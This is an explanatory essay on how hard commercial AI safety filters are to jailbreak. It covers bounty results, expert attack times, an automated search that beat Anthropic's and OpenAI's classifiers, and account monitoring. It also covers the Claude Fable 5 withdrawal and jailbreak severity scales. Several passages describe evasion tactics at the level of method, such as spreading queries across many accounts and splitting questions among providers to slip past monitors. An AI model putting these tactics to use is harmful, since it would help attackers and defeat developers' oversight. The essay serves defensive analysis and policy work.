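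Anthropic argues that two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They could see from the automated grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real offender could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the filters. Both points are fair, though the first matters less for an attacker expert enough to judge the answers. Grading errors probably made little difference, since Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

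The two tests don't show that the demonstration's filter was weaker than the prototype tested in the bounty. The demonstration accounted for 44% of the combined hours, so if both filters had been equally hard to break per hour of effort, a single universal jailbreak would have turned up there rather than in the bounty about 44% of the time. The demonstration's task was also easier, with eight questions to the bounty's ten.

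### Specialists

Most participants in an open contest are not among the best attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage cascade, but needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so. The paper doesn't give their hours or costs, so nobody can compare their effort directly with that of contest participants.

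Bounty participants spent 1,736 hours on the final system, which combines the probe and classifier, without finding a universal jailbreak. In the 2025 demonstration, participants had already spent about 2,600 hours when the first of them answered every question, assuming effort was spread evenly over the week. The newer system may well be stronger, as its lower rate of serious vulnerabilities suggests, but this result is not enough to establish that.

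The UK AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards in partnership with the companies, has the best figures on how much effort experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. To count, a jailbreak had to extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. The table shows how long the experts needed in four comparisons.

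| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

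The claim that jailbreaking became 40 times harder in six months is based on the first row of the table. The two attacks were similarly effective, as the older model complied with 98% of harmful requests and the newer one with 89%. But the comparison covers only two models, from 2024 and 2025, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. On other subjects, the same table lists ten minutes as the time an expert needs to jailbreak a model.

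Expert time is also "a pretty rough metric", according to Davies, who presented these results for the institute. The attack that broke the older model was already public, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it, which makes the increase look larger than it was. But the institute's attackers also improved during those months, and a team whose skills stayed the same would probably have seen a larger increase.

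In spring 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber requests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. That time is close to the earlier figures for biology, which suggests that strong protection is no longer limited to biology. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

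The improvement seems to come from deliberate work on safeguards rather than from more capable models. Using attacks from a public competition, the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attack, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it understands something that a smaller filter doesn't.

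### An automated search with few limits

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated search beat both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The search's only feedback was whether the service blocked each request. It took about $330 and 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries to beat OpenAI's. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

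The dollar figures cover only the search itself and leave out the months of development the institute's researchers needed before they could run it, so the full attack cost much more. Even with their help, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it. Anthropic designed its filters to resist less skilled people with less time and fewer queries, so this search is outside their intended scope. Once somebody has built such a tool, however, reusing it costs very little.

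The accounts were also exempt from bans. OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account after repeated flags. The exemption matters because the attacks took so many queries. The search against Anthropic's filters used more than twice as many queries as there were chats in the entire 2025 demonstration. If the service had blocked just one query in ten and closed each account after 50 blocks, the attacker would have needed about 1,300 accounts. Someone with stolen accounts might manage that, but would struggle to do it unnoticed.

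Developers now run automated searches of their own. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, alongside tests by its own experts and outsiders. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that computing would cost about $1 million, or roughly 3,000 times the $330 in the institute's test. Some imbalance is to be expected, because a defender has to look for many weaknesses while an attacker needs only one. The amount of computing also doesn't show how many weaknesses the search missed, because a search can keep repeating the same unproductive approaches.

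### Published defences

Researchers who attack a published defence can usually read how it works before they start. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences its researchers examined. These included defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

Developers normally test a new defence against existing attacks, which can make it look much stronger than it is, as happened with FAR.AI's open pipeline. The study is therefore a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate in a paper that introduces a new filter. It is less informative about a large commercial service, where the company can keep parts of the design secret, change them without notice and ban people who probe them. These measures make an attack slower and more expensive but don't make the underlying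 classifier more accurate, which is why the institute's search could succeed with so little information.

### Models released since July 2026

The evidence is thinner for the newest models, and much of it comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI claims in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. It bases this on offline tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. It also replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks with its latest attacker models. The overview gives no hours, costs or success rates for any of this, so an outsider can't tell whether breaking Astra takes an expert twice as long as breaking Sol or 20 times as long.

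FAR.AI's July comparison is independent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a minimum cost of about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and Sol, but that figure applies only to an attacker who draws attacks at random from a fixed library. The UK AI Security Institute's experts work quite differently. The institute had not listed a second Trends Report among its publications by late October 2026, so its comparison of successive models still ends with systems from 2025.

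### Always breakable, but at a higher price

One reading of this record is that filters fail, because skilled attackers have eventually broken every system they tested seriously. The unbroken systems are weak counterexamples because their attackers may have stopped too early. Fable 5 and Sol withstood a fixed library of jailbreaks in July. Anthropic's combined probe and classifier withstood human attackers, but they spent fewer hours on it than attackers spent on the 2025 demonstration.

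The other reading is that filters work, because the cost of breaking some of them has risen from minutes to hours of expert time, and from copying a public prompt to developing a new attack. How much protection this gives depends on how long an attacker is willing to try. Suppose an expert needs μ hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. The chance of success within *T* hours is then

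$$1 - e^{-T/\mu}$$

Someone who gives up after two hours would almost certainly break a system that takes ten minutes on average, but would have only a 25% chance of breaking one that takes seven hours. Someone who continues for a 40-hour working week would break either. An increase of this size therefore stops many casual attackers but hardly any determined experts. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, so the safeguards probably protect against amateurs much better than these numbers indicate.

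That advantage disappears if an expert publishes the jailbreak, since a novice can then copy it. The figures for finding a jailbreak are therefore a good guide to the effort the first attacker needs. They are a good guide to the effort other attackers need only while the jailbreak stays secret or after the company has fixed the weakness.

Making attacks harder can be worthwhile even if every filter eventually fails. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. The delay is limited because other developers will release models with the same abilities and weaker safeguards, or none. In July 2026 the institute found that leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months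 through most of 2025. For cyber abilities, even a perfect filter on the best closed model would give defenders only about half a year.

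## Monitoring accounts, grading jailbreaks and repairing filters

A filter that checks each exchange separately treats an attacker's ten-thousandth attempt just like the first. A company can do better by recording attempts and looking for patterns across them. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran its own automated search for jailbreaks, recommends this "batch-level" monitoring because it doubts that better classifiers alone would stop such a search.

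### Counting flags

The simplest monitor counts how often the filters flag each account. Suppose they wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless requests, and a user sends 1,000 requests a month. Her account then gets half a flag a month on average. If the flags are independent, the chance of *k* or more in a month is

$$P(K \ge k) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\lambda^i}{i!}$$

where λ is the average, here 0.5. For five flags the chance is about 0.017%, or one harmless user in 5,800. If the filters flag one in ten of an attacker's attempts, the attacker reaches five flags after about 50.

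A rule of five flags a month would still pick out about 1,700 innocent accounts on a service with ten million such users. In practice the flags aren't independent, because a filter that misreads one virology question will probably misread the next. If it wrongly flags 2% of a virologist's 1,000 monthly requests, she averages 20 flags a month, and an automatic ban at five would lock out almost every busy virologist. The count is more useful for choosing which accounts a person or a stronger model should review than for automatic bans, and the reviewer should preferably compare each account with others that do similar work.

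### Why a large search shows up in bulk

The institute's search against Anthropic's filters took 660,000 queries. A user sending 100 requests a day would take 18 years to send that many, so the volume alone would expose the search if it ran on one account. But an attacker can spread the queries over thousands of accounts, leaving only the pattern of flags as evidence.

Let *f* be the share of ordinary traffic that the filters flag, *p* the share of the attack's queries that they flag, and *N* the number of queries. The attack's flags exceed the number expected from ordinary traffic by

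$$z = \frac{N(p-f)}{\sqrt{N f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{p-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

standard deviations. Suppose *f* is 0.05% and *p* is 0.1%, so the attack's queries look almost as innocent as everyone else's. A flag on a single query is then weak evidence, since it only doubles the odds that the query belongs to an attack. Over 660,000 queries, though, ordinary traffic would produce about 330 flags, give or take 18, and the attack would produce 660. That is a *z* of 18, far beyond anything chance could explain. A real search would probably trigger many more flags, because it learns from the blocks.

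If the attacker splits the search over 6,600 accounts, each account sends 100 queries and averages 0.1 flags, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary account. The company could not detect that difference from any single account's count. It has to link the accounts, for example by a shared payment card, network address or sign-up time, or by nearly identical text, and then add up their flags. None of these links is conclusive, because students at one university share a network and a security class may all submit the same exercise.

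Since *z* grows with the square root of *N*, the method works much better against automated searches than against skilled people, who send fewer queries. With the same flag rates and only 50 queries, *z* is 0.16, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Harmless questions that add up

Someone planning a weapon can also ask for each part separately, so that no single question looks dangerous. To catch this, a monitor has to read the questions as a sequence. Let $r_i$ be how many times likelier question *i* is from someone making a weapon than from an ordinary user. After *n* questions,

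$$\text{odds of a weapons project} = \text{initial odds} \times r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$$

Suppose one account in a million belongs to someone making a weapon, and each of twelve questions has an *r* of 3. One question raises the odds to three in a million. All twelve multiply the original odds by $3^{12}$, or 531,441, which gives a probability of about 35%. That easily justifies a careful review, but not a report to the police.

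Multiplying in this way exaggerates the evidence when innocent people also ask the questions together. A toxicologist who asks the first four is likely to ask the other eight as part of the same project. If she is as likely to ask those eight as someone making a weapon, they add no evidence, so the product stays at 81 and the probability stays below one in 10,000. The monitor therefore has to detect combinations of questions that make sense for making a weapon but not for research, such as questions about a toxin together with questions about getting around suppliers' checks.

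Rereading an account's whole history would take a great deal of compute. At about 20,000 tokens per exchange, the average in Anthropic's cost estimate for its first classifiers, a history of 1,000 exchanges comes to 20 million tokens, far more than a model like Gemini can read at once. It takes less compute to have a model summarise each exchange in 100 tokens and give the monitor the summaries, which total 100,000 tokens. But a summary may leave out a detail that matters later, because the exchange looked harmless on its own.

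Sequence monitoring also depends on how long the provider keeps data. If someone spreads the twelve questions over six months and the provider deletes everything after 30 days, the monitor can examine only about two questions at a time. Keeping text longer exposes every user to leaks and legal demands. Keeping only the number of flags is less intrusive, but a plan made of harmless-looking questions may not produce any. Some business customers have contracts that require the provider to store no text, so only checks during the conversation can protect against misuse there.

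### Bans, new accounts and other providers

A banned attacker can open another account with no history, but bans still make attacks more expensive. The institute's search was exempt from bans and spent $330 on queries. Without the exemption, it might have used up roughly 1,300 accounts, which would have cost about $13,000 at an assumed $10 each. If identity checks raised the price of a usable account to $100, the same number would cost $130,000, with no change to the classifier. Such checks also take away the anonymity that many harmless users want, and they hardly affect an expert who needs only 50 tries.

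FAR.AI warned in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that an attacker whom one model refuses can move to the next. An attacker can also split a project among companies. If three companies each receive four of the twelve questions, none of them can get past the factor of 81.

Companies could counter this by sharing what they find. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director describes a system through which member firms exchange information about threats, and lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. Sharing information about users is also much harder than sharing techniques, because a mistaken suspicion could follow an innocent person from one provider to the next.

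### Fewer filters for vetted users

A company that can't tell attackers from defenders by their requests can vet users in advance and give the approved group fewer filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest example because they share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strict filters. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

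A hypothetical example shows when it is safe to give vetted users an unfiltered model. Suppose a public service has ten million users, 100 of whom want help with an attack, and its filters stop all but five of them. A vetted tier has 2,000 users and no filters, but only one vetted user in 10,000 has bad intentions. The expected number of attackers in that tier is 0.2, so it is much safer than the filtered service. But if thieves take over one vetted account in 500, four thieves get an unfiltered model, and most of the advantage disappears.

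The protection therefore depends on login security and continued monitoring as much as on the vetting. Counting flags works poorly here because professional attack testers routinely trigger them. The monitor has to compare each account's activity with the work the company approved it for.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials and said its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

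Officials spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that placed the models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* explains that the order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

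The administration feared that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos abilities that threaten national security. An official told Axios that other models did not concern the government in the same way, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

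Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report." She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ordinarily ask and that AI models need to answer. Anthropic had given her the report, so her opinion is useful but not wholly independent.

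The eight-model test is good evidence that this particular output gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have produced from Fable 5, which mattered more to a government worried about the model behind the filters. One report's list of outputs isn't enough to answer that question.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the vetted tier, to selected US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

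By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's defence weakens the case for its repair. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the block hinders an attacker little, while developers get more false alarms in ordinary coding. The new classifier would matter much more if the technique could have got stronger help from Fable 5 than the report showed.

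One person told Axios that the episode amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would hesitate to release a model against the White House's wishes. Anthropic asked for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff to help test them.

### Four axes of severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale adds up scores on four axes:

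- *capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- *breadth*: how many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on
- *ease of weaponization*: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- *discoverability*: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. The capability gain is lower if only some of a jailbroken model's answers work and only an expert can tell which ones.

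The jailbreak, scores and point bands in this example are invented. The jailbreak gets a model to write working exploits for one common type of website flaw. It saves experts several days and works on many sites, but the user has to reword the prompt repeatedly. For simplicity, each axis runs from 0 to 4 and every four points raise the level by one, so a total of 1 to 4 is CJS-1 and 13 to 16 is CJS-4.

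| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher reports it in confidence | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | CJS-2 |
| Someone posts it online | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 | CJS-3 |
| Free tools can do the same | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | 0 | CJS-0 |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Publication raises the level because many more people can use the technique, and better free tools lower it to zero because the jailbreak no longer gives attackers anything new. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but every scanner detects it now.

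*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's other examples, a rating of CJS-4 for a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks and CJS-0 for a database attack copied from common tutorials.

Adding the scores makes sense on an exponential scale. If each point multiplies the expected damage by the same factor *k*, the damage is proportional to

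$$k^{\,g+b+e+d}$$

where the letters stand for the scores on the four axes. But equal weights would also let a popular trick of little use outrank a dangerous secret. With the invented bands, a capability gain of 1 and full marks elsewhere gives 13 points, or CJS-4, while a gain of 4 with scores of 1, 1 and 0 gives only 6. Anthropic's draft allows a company to correct the second case, because it can raise the calculated level for a severe result such as a new flaw in widely used software. It can't correct the first, because the draft doesn't allow anyone to lower the level.

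Amazon's finding would rate CJS-0 under the rule on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that outcome, since it wrote the scale after its own incident. The rule is still reasonable, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do is a poor reason for an emergency response. It is hard to decide, though, whether to score what testers have obtained so far or what the technique could plausibly obtain.

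### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but nobody has confirmed that the company helped write the framework.

The Forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four axes. Capability gain and scope make up its severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood.

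| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Attacks about as capable as the unguarded model's |
| Bottom score for breadth or scope | Works on one vulnerability | Works on one action or target |
| Bottom score for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Very high spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
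| Top score for discovery | Already public, or nearly so | Anyone can look it up |

In the Forum's version, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, according to Tom's Hardware. This should keep a famous but nearly useless trick from getting a high rating. A jailbreak with no capability gain can still do harm, but companies are supposed to handle it under their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. An example is getting a model to flood a website with traffic, a service that criminals already sell.

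The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports that it also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. It would be useful to have several organisations score the same jailbreak separately, because a shared scale helps little if a developer and a government assign it different levels.

Software security already has a standard scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a type of security problem, organisations need such a scale to decide what to fix first. But a jailbreak is harder to score than a software flaw, because it may work on one try and fail on the next, and a new version of the model may be more or less vulnerable to it.

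*Jailbreak Evaluation*, by 0DIN, an organisation that pays bounties for jailbreaks, describes a score with different priorities. The score gives 40% of the weight to how many models and vendors the jailbreak affects, 30% to how well it adapts to other subjects and 30% to how dangerous the output is. Neither cyber scale measures the number of companies affected, which matters to anyone coordinating a repair. But 0DIN's formula has no separate term for what attackers can already do with other tools.

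All three rate what a technique could do. According to Kumari, Microsoft recommends judging an actual incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to a system. A company needs both ratings because the harm a jailbreak causes depends not only on its severity but also on how quickly the company fixes it and whether the model controls important software.

### How fast a fix can ship

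The speed of a repair depends on what the developer changes. Lowering a classifier's threshold or rewriting a filter's written policy can take effect almost immediately. Retraining a classifier takes longer because the team needs examples of the attack and of similar harmless requests. Fable 5's new classifier was ready, and CAISI had tested it, within 18 days of the order.

Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

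Google argues that repairing such weaknesses "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both views can be right, because a developer can often block a known technique quickly but needs much longer to remove the weakness that made it possible. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's search is a general procedure that can find new prompts after a company has blocked the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against the procedure itself and are still testing them with the institute.

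To check a repair, the developer first reruns the reported attack. If about 300 attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the filter blocks at least 99% of such attempts, provided they vary in wording and subject and include variations that the classifier did not see in training. The developer also has to measure false alarms on the harmless work closest to the attack, which for Fable 5 meant coding and debugging. Finally, it should rerun the whole jailbreak library in case the repair has opened another gap.

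### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer has to learn of a jailbreak before it can grade it or repair the filter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays researchers who break its Constitutional Classifiers. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which Anthropic grades with an internal rubric. OpenAI also runs a bounty for CBRN jailbreaks.

Both programmes require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that Anthropic's terms bar participants from discussing a jailbreak without the company's permission, even after the company has fixed it. The terms also don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it.

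Secrecy is easier to defend for jailbreaks that reveal weapons information than for most software flaws, since publishing such a jailbreak could give many people dangerous information before the company blocks it. That risk justifies withholding the prompt and the answers from the public for a time, but not hiding the jailbreak from governments or from other companies that need to repair their own filters.

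Researchers outside the bounty programmes have fewer options. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, if they have such programmes at all. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products, where they can't describe a technique and receive no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from answering, because a written record of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

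Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to the pressure Anthropic faced after the June withdrawal. They want the same terms for CBRN jailbreaks.

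They also complain that developers grade jailbreak reports themselves, even though a company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to play down successful attacks. They propose a public rubric, with appeals to an independent expert. The two cyber scales partly provide such a rubric, but they don't cover biology or chemistry.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep quiet for a limited period while the companies made repairs, then publish a general account and receive credit and payment. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain from a larger role for outsiders. But software security has worked in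 a similar way since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the affected companies.

A single body holding many working jailbreaks would attract thieves, so it would need strong security and should probably delete prompts it no longer needs. It would also need companies to agree to take part. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers don't yet have to respond to these reports.
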